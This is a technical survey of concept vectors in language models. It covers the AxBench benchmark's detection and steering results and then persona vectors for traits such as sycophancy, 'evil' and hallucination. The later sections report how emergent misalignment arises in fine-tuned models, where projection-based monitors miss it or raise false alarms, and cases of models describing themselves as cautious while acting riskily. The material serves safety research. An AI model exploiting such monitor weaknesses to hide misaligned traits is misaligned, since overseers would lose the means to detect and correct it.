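A fair comparison between two kinds of concept vector changes only the method and keeps the network, the layer and the example inputs the same. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared fifteen methods this way on two language models, using two tests. The detection test measures presence by checking whether the vector can pick out texts that contain the concept. The steering test adds the vector to the activations while the model writes and checks whether the concept turns up in the answer.

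The models are the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, open models from Google with roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues took activations from layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 of the larger one. Each of the four layers has its own list of 500 concepts, with descriptions such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos".

### Writing the examples

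Collecting texts by hand for so many concepts would be slow, so GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote most of them. For each concept the procedure is as follows:

1. GPT-4o mini decides whether the concept belongs to ordinary text, code or mathematics, and the researchers draw instructions of that kind from public datasets.
2. GPT-4o mini answers 72 of these instructions and works the concept into every answer. These are the positive examples.
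3. The Gemma model under test answers 72 other instructions, drawn from all three kinds, without being told about any concept. These negative examples are the same for every concept.
4. For the test set only, GPT-4o mini also writes hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. A text about the company Apple could be a hard negative for "apple trees".

The 144 training examples for one concept cost less than a cent. The positive examples can be odd, because the concept usually has nothing to do with the instruction. For example, GPT-4o mini had to list minor noble houses from a series of fantasy novels and include the concept of online gambling, so it compared one house to a slot machine.

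### Detection and AUROC

Each method scores every token, usually by taking the dot product of the token's activations with the concept vector, and then combines the token scores into one score per text. The AxBench paper describes the combined score as the highest token score in one place and as the average in another. Goldberg and colleagues found that this choice can matter a good deal, so anyone repeating the test should check which one the code uses.

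The measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, with ties counting half. Suppose two texts with the concept score 0.9 and 0.6, and two without it score 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs, only the pair with scores 0.6 and 0.7 is ranked incorrectly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't require a threshold.

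### The steering score

To steer the model, Wu and colleagues change the activations a at every token to

a′ = a + α · v

where v is the concept vector and α is the strength. The model then answers ten general instructions in up to 128 tokens each, at 14 different strengths. For each concept, five of the instructions serve to pick the best strength and the other five supply the score.

A judge, which is another language model, rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: does the answer contain the concept, does it respond to the instruction, and is it fluent? The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

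score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, slightly less than their ordinary average of 1.33. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, as it is for an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question.

Under this rule, the lowest score above zero is 1, for three ratings of 1, so an average of 0.24 means that at least 76% of the answers failed completely on at least one of the three questions.

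### Sparse autoencoder features as concept vectors

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. Each entry in the list, called a feature, has an encoder vector that determines how active the feature is and a decoder vector that the feature contributes to the rebuilt activations. For feature f, with encoder e, decoder d, offset b and threshold θ,

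z_f = a · e_f + b_f if this is at least θ_f, and 0 otherwise

rebuilt activations = Σ_f z_f · d_f + constant

Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of active features. It uses no concept labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents. Language models wrote short descriptions of the features in Google's Gemma-2 autoencoders, and the website Neuronpedia published them. AxBench took its concepts from those descriptions. It uses a feature's encoder vector to detect a concept and its decoder vector to steer the model. This resembles the planted-mark experiments, where the filter is better for reading a concept and the pattern is better for changing it.

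### Results

The table gives averages over the four layers. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model by learning a small update instead of changing every weight. A dash means the test does not apply.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
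| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen on training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

In the steering test, prompting means putting an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request. In the detection test, it means having the judge read the text and rate how strongly the concept is present. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning, and its lead grew with model size. On the 2B model, prompting scored 0.70 and 0.73 in the two settings, about level with LoReFT. On the 9B model, it scored 1.07, compared with 0.77 for LoReFT. The full fine-tuning figure covers only 20 concepts.

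For detection, the difference of means, the probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically indistinguishable. The autoencoder features did much worse, mostly because the published labels pointed to the wrong ones. When Wu and colleagues instead searched the autoencoder for the feature that best separated the training examples, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the autoencoder usually did have a feature that could detect the concept. They acknowledge that the labels tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas, which accounts for at least part of the low score.

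A token's effect on a classifier trained to recognise a concept is a poor measure of whether the concept is present. Two gradient methods that score tokens by this effect had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.25, where guessing would give 0.5. Reversing the second method's ranking would have given 0.75.

### The best detector need not steer best

The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. Searching for better autoencoder features raised the detection score by 0.22 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. This comparison is cleaner because only the choice of feature changed. A researcher who used AUROC to judge the vectors' quality would have learned almost nothing about which ones could change the model's output.

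The example of the striped images shows one way this can happen. The concept moved the activations of a two-unit layer along (1, 0), a bright background moved them along (1, 1), and the classifier's vector was (1, −1). Adding the classifier's vector, scaled to length 1, with a strength of 4 moves activations of (0, 0) to about (2.8, −2.8). No image in the example had a negative value on the second unit, so the layers above would receive activations unlike any they normally process. Adding the pattern, (1, 0), with the same strength gives (4, 0), which at least lies in the direction that real stripes move the activations.

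This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference of means is a pattern vector and most of its answers still scored zero. ReFT-r1 also trains on the model's output, learning a single vector v for both detection and steering. The dot product of v with each token's activation measures the concept, and the average of the largest dot products sets the steering strength. v is trained to make the model more likely to write the positive examples when it is added at that strength, with a penalty that keeps the other dot products small. ReFT-r1 scored 0.938 for detection and 0.543 for steering, so one vector can do reasonably well at both, though there is no particular reason to expect this from a method that isn't trained on the model's output.

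A good steering score shows that later layers respond to the vector. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the concept without steering, since strong enough steering can produce behaviour that the model would otherwise never show.

### Vectors trained on the model's output

The supervised steering vector's score of 0.026 is surprisingly low, because that vector is trained to make the positive examples more likely. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of vector with the same language-modelling loss and averaged 0.65 over the same four layers. Their main changes were to search over training settings and to use a random steering strength at each training step. In AxBench, the vector was trained at one fixed strength and tested at others, which probably explains much of the failure.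 A method can therefore score low because of how it was trained.

The follow-up's own method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the answer with the concept more likely than the other when the vector is added to the activations, and less likely when the vector's direction is removed from them. RePS removes the direction with the formula Li and colleagues used in their tests of faithfulness measures, but it leaves an activation unchanged if its dot product with the vector is negative, since there is then no concept to remove. For example, with v = (1, 0), the activation (−3, 2) stays the same.

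RePS vectors beat those trained with the language-modelling loss in all four layers and averaged 0.72, compared with 0.89 for prompting. For detection, Wu, Yu and colleagues found that the language-modelling vectors had the higher AUROC on the Gemma-2 models, although the two vectors for a concept usually pointed in similar directions. They suspect that the language-modelling loss finds directions tied to individual words, which are good for detecting a concept in text. Consistent with this, the language-modelling vectors made the model repeat single words when applied too strongly, while the RePS vectors still produced phrases.

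The gap in steering is modest, and the researchers tuned all the settings on just three concepts, chosen with the help of RePS vectors, so some of the gap may be luck. But the reversal matches the pattern in AxBench, and the two vectors here came from the same examples and differed only in the training objective.

The methods ranked differently again when the task was to suppress a concept. The researchers applied the vectors in reverse and replaced the concept rating with 2 minus that rating. The language-modelling vectors were very slightly ahead on Gemma-2, and RePS was ahead on the larger Gemma-3 models. A prompt that told the model to avoid the concept did better than either. Vectors did better than prompts when the user tried to talk the model out of its instructions. The user's message can contradict a prompt but cannot directly change a vector. On 20 simple rules, such as answering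 in capital letters, RePS scored 0.87 on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3, and a prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.43.

### Better labels for autoencoder features

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had underestimated sparse autoencoders. Their concepts, labels and layers (17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B) differ from AxBench's. They matched features with tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" in the sports forum, instead of asking a language model to describe each feature. A feature predicts that a post has a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored each match with F1, calculated as if only one post in 1,000 had the tag. For a tag that 10% of posts have, each false positive then counts 111 times, so only features that rarely fire on other topics score well. From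 the candidates that also seemed likely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches.

Steering with these features and labels in several cases scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but still lower than prompting. The claim in the paper's full title, that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, is true of the published score for the difference of means on this model, about 0.24. But Jørgensen and Hansen took that score and LoRA's from the earlier paper and did not rerun either method on their own concepts. They did rerun prompting, which improved with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a typical autoencoder label. LoRA and the difference of means might have improved too.

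How the concepts were selected also matters. AxBench drew its concepts more or less at random from the autoencoder's list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the pairs with the clearest match. Their result is good evidence that some features steer well, but someone who starts with a concept may not find a feature that steers it well.

Still, they make a reasonable case that labels were a large part of the problem. They also tested 100 random features with the original Neuronpedia labels, and these scored about as low as in AxBench, so the new layers by themselves don't explain the improvement. On the concept rating alone, their features came close to prompting. They mistakenly write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues chose it separately for each concept. They did use more instructions to choose the strength, 15 compared with five in AxBench.

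### Vectors from an agent's own sentences

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) came to the opposite view of autoencoders in *Retrieval is Enough*, a July preprint. Their system, HARP, gives a language model a searchable collection of 26 million activations with the text around each one, and tools for averaging and subtracting them. To detect a named concept, however, HARP mostly relies on a simpler method, a difference of means over 25 sentences that the model writes as closely matched pairs, with and without the concept.

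This comparison is closer to the original than the Stack Exchange one, since its concepts and labels come from AxBench and it uses layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. But it covers only ten concepts, and the judge is GPT-5 mini. HARP's vectors had an AUROC of 0.892 and a steering score of 0.20, compared with 0.704 and 0.02 for the labelled autoencoder features.

Those steering scores are weak evidence about the methods. In AxBench the autoencoder features scored 0.14 at this layer, seven times as much, so the ten concepts, the new judge or the strengths must have made a large difference. Only one of the ten concepts scored above zero with the autoencoder. Its steering strengths went up to 60, while Jørgensen and Hansen used 100 to 575 one layer higher. If the units are the same, Balasubramanian and Feizi may have steered too weakly. HARP's 0.20 is also close to the 0.16 that an ordinary difference of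 means scored at this layer in AxBench. Both papers' scores for autoencoders can be right, because one tested features that matched their labels unusually well and the other chose features by their labels, however well they matched.

### Who wrote the text

The HARP paper's detection figures are more useful because they separate hard negatives from ordinary ones. Against hard negatives alone, HARP's AUROC was 0.856 and the autoencoder's was 0.693. The test set for each concept has 36 positive examples, 36 ordinary negatives and only two to eight hard ones, so the main AUROC depends almost entirely on the ordinary negatives.

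In AxBench's procedure, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and the five hard negatives, and Gemma wrote the 36 ordinary negatives. A vector that responded only to GPT-4o mini's style, and not to the concept, would score every positive example above all the ordinary negatives and, on average, above half of the hard ones. Its AUROC would be (36 + 2.5) / 41 = 0.94, the same as the best methods in the table. A vector could also separate most of the texts by subject matter, since the positive examples for a code concept are all code and most of the negatives are not.

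Wu and colleagues included word counts as a baseline for this reason, and its score of 0.914 suggests that surface cues are enough to do well on the test. Two other results suggest that the vectors do more than identify the author. The judge, which had no training examples to learn a style from, scored 0.929. HARP's agent wrote both halves of its sentence pairs, so authorship can't have shaped its vectors, and they still did well against the hard negatives. The differences between methods near the top of the table are too small to interpret until someone repeats the test with a single author for all the texts.

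### A vector in every layer

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that a shift adapter scored 0.87 on AxBench with Gemma-2-2B, the highest score for that model mentioned so far. The adapter learns one vector for each layer and adds it to every token of every input. In the same comparison, a difference of means scored 0.21, close to its score in the original test. Prompting had scored 0.70 and 0.73 on this model, so the adapter would beat it if the concepts, instructions and judge were the same, but the similar difference-of-means scores don't establish that they were. The adapter's score also can't be compared directly with that of one vector in one layer, because its vectors were trained together, and it doesn't show whether any of them would detect the concept.

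The paper's other experiments help explain why steering is so fragile. Gröger and colleagues trained adapters for nine behaviours in 18 models, including answering in a given language and copying the input, then scaled and rotated the trained vectors. An adapter kept at least 90% of its effect between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained strength, and up to a rotation of 34 degrees (a cosine of 0.83). Four of the behaviours involve answering in a given language, persona or format. Rotating the vector for one of these towards the vector for another reduced its effect below 90% after 13 degrees.

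The upper end of the 90% range of strengths is only 1.7 times the lower end, while HARP's strengths were 10, 25, 50, 100 and so on, each at least double the last. A search with steps this large can miss the best strengths entirely. These ranges come from adapters with a vector in every layer, and a single vector may behave differently, but they suggest that some low steering scores result from the strength chosen, not the direction.

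### Genre, length and the judge

The original test also had a mismatch between training and test instructions that hurt every trained method. For mathematical concepts, the training instructions came from sets of maths problems, while the test instructions were general requests. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that steering scores differed markedly between text, code and mathematics, and they think this mismatch is the reason. Prompting needs no training examples, so the mismatch didn't affect it, which may explain part of its lead. For the Gemma-3 models, the researchers replaced the training data with ordinary text instructions.

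They also allowed those models 768 tokens per answer instead of 128, because the score rose with length for almost every model they tried. Training vectors on answers without an end marker raised scores too, and the researchers suspect that the judge gives long answers higher scores. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, prompting scored 1.55 and a RePS vector 1.27. Both scores are far above any on Gemma-2, but the answers were longer, the training data was new and the 100 concepts were different, so the gap isn't evidence that larger models are easier to steer.

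Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge gave some answers a concept rating of 0 even though they clearly contained the concept. They also had a small group of Danish students rate answers. The students were more generous than the judge on some questions, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method. The paper names the judge as GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4o mini in another. A study that uses a different judge should rescore some of the original answers with it, because changing a concept rating from 0 to 1 can raise the steering score from 0 to 1 or more.

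All the models in these tests have at most 27 billion parameters, and nearly all the detection results come from the two smallest. Prompting improved so much between 2 and 9 billion parameters that its lead could well be larger in bigger models, which follow instructions better. Nobody has measured whether the best detector and the best steering vector would also differ more in bigger models.

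## Character traits read from a projection

The AxBench concepts were topics that a text can contain. A character trait such as flattery is harder to spot because it lies in how a model answers, whatever the topic. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, computed concept vectors for traits that included sycophancy, "evil" and hallucination (making things up). They used projections onto these vectors to predict a trait before the model begins its answer, detect character changes after fine-tuning, and screen training data. Other teams have since tried the method on newer models, with mixed results.

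### From a description to a vector

The procedure starts from a short description of the trait. For sycophancy, this could be "agrees with the user whether or not the user is right". It then goes as follows:

1. A language model turns the description into a scoring rubric, a set of questions and five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite.
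2. The model under study answers 20 questions under each prompt.
3. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The analyst discards incoherent answers and those that don't show what their prompt asked for.
4. For each remaining answer, the analyst averages the activations over the answer's tokens in one layer.
5. The persona vector for that layer is the mean over the sycophantic answers minus the mean over the others.

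This gives one vector per layer, and researchers use steering to choose among them. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, define the best layer as the one where steering raises the trait score most. Middle to late layers usually work best. Some studies, including *Persona Matters* (2026), use one layer for all traits. *Persona Matters* also computes vectors from the prompt's tokens or from its last token alone. The filter also varies. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which covers a small Llama model, keeps answers to the trait prompts if they score above 50 and answers to the opposite prompts if they score below 50.

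Like any difference of means, a persona vector also picks up distractors, such as length or warmth if the sycophantic answers are longer or warmer than the others. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removes part of this problem by generating each answer once and having the model read it after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The wording of the answer then can't cause the difference. The directions found this way still overlapped by about 18% with directions for writing style, far more than random directions would.

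### Steering as the test of quality

The true direction of sycophancy is unknown, so researchers judge a persona vector mainly by steering. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, scaled the push to the model's own activations:

a′ = a + c · μ · v/|v|

Here μ is the average length of the activations in that layer. If μ is 50 and c is 0.1, the push has length 5. GPT-4.1-mini scored the steered and unsteered answers to 20 neutral prompts that were not used to make the vector. The difference between the two scores measured the effect of steering.

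One study extracted vectors for the traits evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous at 17 points during the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of the training text, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. Humour barely emerged by the end of the first stage of training. The pattern was similar in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model.

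The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Two quite different directions can therefore steer the same trait, so a vector that steers successfully isn't necessarily the best one to project onto.

Zeng and colleagues tested a much longer list of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scored at least 70 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it "steerable" if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. By my count of their results, 28 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Sycophancy, hallucination and exaggeration were among the traits that gained most. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

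Steering towards such a trait is a weak test of its vector's quality. A trait that starts at 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points, however good the vector is. Zeng and colleagues steered only towards the traits, and steering away from them would be a better test.

The procedure can also fail before it produces a vector. When a system prompt contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the positive examples. A vector computed from a fine-tuned variant of the model produced the trait in the original, so a failed extraction isn't evidence that the model lacks the direction.

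The judge is another weakness because it both filters the examples used to make the vector and scores the steered answers. If it mistakes politeness for sycophancy, the vector will contain politeness and the steered answers will still score well. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found high agreement between their judge and human ratings, and repeated the scoring with a second judge model. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, including for its own answers. They checked it against GPT-4.1-mini on three traits in another model, and the two judges gave similar curves.

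### The projection before the answer

To use a vector as a monitor, Chen and colleagues projected the activations at the last prompt token onto it, before the model began its answer. They correlated this projection with the judge's trait score for the answer, across prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it.

The range of prompts matters a great deal for such a correlation. Suppose a model gives four answers under each of three system prompts:

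| System prompt | Projections | Sycophancy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids flattery | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0, 20, 0, 20 |
| Says nothing about it | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 40, 60, 40, 60 |
| Asks for flattery | 9, 9, 11, 11 | 80, 100, 80, 100 |

The Pearson correlation over all 12 answers is 0.91. Within each row, it is exactly 0. The projection shows which system prompt the model received, but the operator could learn that by reading the prompt. It doesn't help pick out the more flattering answers among ordinary conversations, where a monitor would be most useful.

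However, a good vector can still show a weak correlation within one type of prompt. Suppose the projections are the same as before, but each unit of projection adds 10 points to the score and the scores also vary at random with a standard deviation of 20. The expected correlation is then about 0.86 over all the prompts and 0.45 within one type. The vector is equally informative in both cases, but the projections vary less within a type, so random variation accounts for more of the differences in score. Analysts should therefore report both correlations and how much the projections vary within each type.

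Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B give a real example of the same problem, although the forecast came from gradients instead of a projection. Nadaf used the first step of fine-tuning to predict how far the model's preference would later move towards harmful answers on each group of test questions. The forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.77 to 0.80. But across the groups, the forecasts for training on insecure code also correlated at 0.99 with those for training on the same code presented as teaching material. Nadaf concluded that the forecast mostly identified questions on which the model's preference moves easily, whichever of the two datasets it is trained on.

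### Describing a trait and acting on it

Even a strong correlation within one type of prompt would only show that the activations encode the trait, not that the model uses it. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) found that activations in Llama 3.1 could encode the correct relation between words, such as "antonym", even when the model gave a wrong answer.

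Steering shows that moving along the vector changes the output, but the result depends on which output the researcher scores. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured risk-taking with two questionnaires and two games in which the player risks losing points by turning over more cards or pumping a balloon further. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors.

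Five of the nine kinds of vector came from descriptions of a personality, and one of these followed the recipe of Chen and colleagues. These five changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed play in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Vectors computed from the model's own choices in the games changed play in all 16 combinations but barely affected the questionnaires. Only 7% of their effect on play in one game carried over to the other.

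The researchers then added one vector of each kind with opposite signs. In 69% to 89% of these combinations, the model described itself as more cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse. A projection onto a vector built from a personality description may therefore track a model's self-description better than its behavior. This remains a hypothesis because the study tested steering rather than projections, and covered only one trait in small models. It is still a good reason to check a monitor against actions as well as written answers.

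### Shifts after fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning on the same prompts removes the differences between prompts. The shift is the change in the average activations, projected onto the persona vector:

shift = (mean activations after − mean activations before) · v/|v|

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether such shifts reveal emergent misalignment. This occurs when a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters using LoRA, saved a checkpoint every ten steps, and measured each checkpoint's activations on 115 neutral prompts. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned.

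The researchers fitted a regression from shifts to misalignment on four training datasets and tested it on three others, with 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. The table compares a single persona vector for "evil" with seven trait directions, including those for honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy. A random forest is a regression that averages many decision trees, so it can fit curved relations.

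| Shifts along | Regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" vector | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven trait directions | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |

A single persona vector worked fairly well on unseen datasets, but it wrongly flagged one in four safe checkpoints. Seven directions ranked the checkpoints no better than one with the same type of regression, and did better only when the regression could combine them non-linearly. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as formality and humour did much worse even with a random forest, missing 37% of the dangerous checkpoints.

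False alarms occur because harmless training also moves the activations. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on either risky advice about extreme sports or harmless answers to the same questions. In the Llama and Qwen models, the harmless data moved the activations along the seven directions about 70% as far as the risky data did, yet fewer than 0.5% of the answers from the models trained on harmless data were misaligned. The size of a shift is therefore poor evidence of misalignment unless it is compared with the shift from harmless training.

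The monitor rarely gave advance warning. It raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It also transferred unevenly to larger models. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers refitted it on data from that model, after which it missed 16%. Projections are easy to compute, but interpreting them requires labelled runs, which take more work to produce.

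The method of fine-tuning also matters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with full fine-tuning and with LoRA updates of different ranks, where a lower rank allows only a simpler update. The cosine between the change in activations and a misalignment vector fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.11 at rank 32, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 with full fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell with it, from 10% to 5%, 1% and 0.3%.

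This agreement is encouraging, but the vector came from models made misaligned with LoRA, which favours a match with the LoRA runs. The negative cosine is also weak evidence about the effect of the insecure code, because full fine-tuning on secure code moved the activations against the vector by nearly the same amount.

### Pushing during training

A correlation between shifts and behaviour does not show that the shifts cause the misalignment. Nadaf tested this by removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked learning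 in general and not only the spread of misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt obtained an apparently opposite result. When they steered a model away from the misalignment vector while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering with random vectors of the same length did not raise it. Training may have compensated for the steering by moving the weights towards misalignment, a change that would have remained once the steering stopped. Chen and colleagues used the same mechanism in reverse, steering towards the unwanted trait during training so that the weights would need to change less in that direction. Nadaf removed the direction entirely, so training could not compensate along it.

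### Forecasts from the training data

Chen and colleagues also used projections before any fine-tuning, to predict what a dataset would teach. Their measure, the projection difference, compares the training answers with the answers the model would have given to the same prompts:

projection difference = average projection of the training answers − average projection of the model's own answers

If the training answers project to 6 on the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers to 2, the difference is 4, and training should make the model more sycophantic. If both project to 6, the prompts probably invite flattery and the model has little new to learn. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the method found trait-promoting examples that neither people nor a judge model would easily have noticed.

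Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, pursue the same aim with pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They search for sparse autoencoder features that differ between the two groups, and use them to guess what a model will learn. They also describe how to subtract a concept score s from the reward r that training maximises:

r′ = r − λ · s

where λ sets the strength of the correction. They name the projection onto a steering vector as one possible score. To test such corrections, they planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. Correcting the reward and steering during training both substantially reduced the planted traits. This supports the use of concept vectors to control training, but it doesn't test whether a projection forecasts how strong a trait will become.

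Researchers can also forecast a fine-tuned model's traits without vectors. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a fine-tuned model shows a trait on prompts like its training data and on prompts from other domains. After both rates are transformed with the inverse of the cumulative normal curve, the relationship between them is often close to linear across models and training settings. This approach requires fine-tuning the model first, while the projection difference needs only the training data and the original model.
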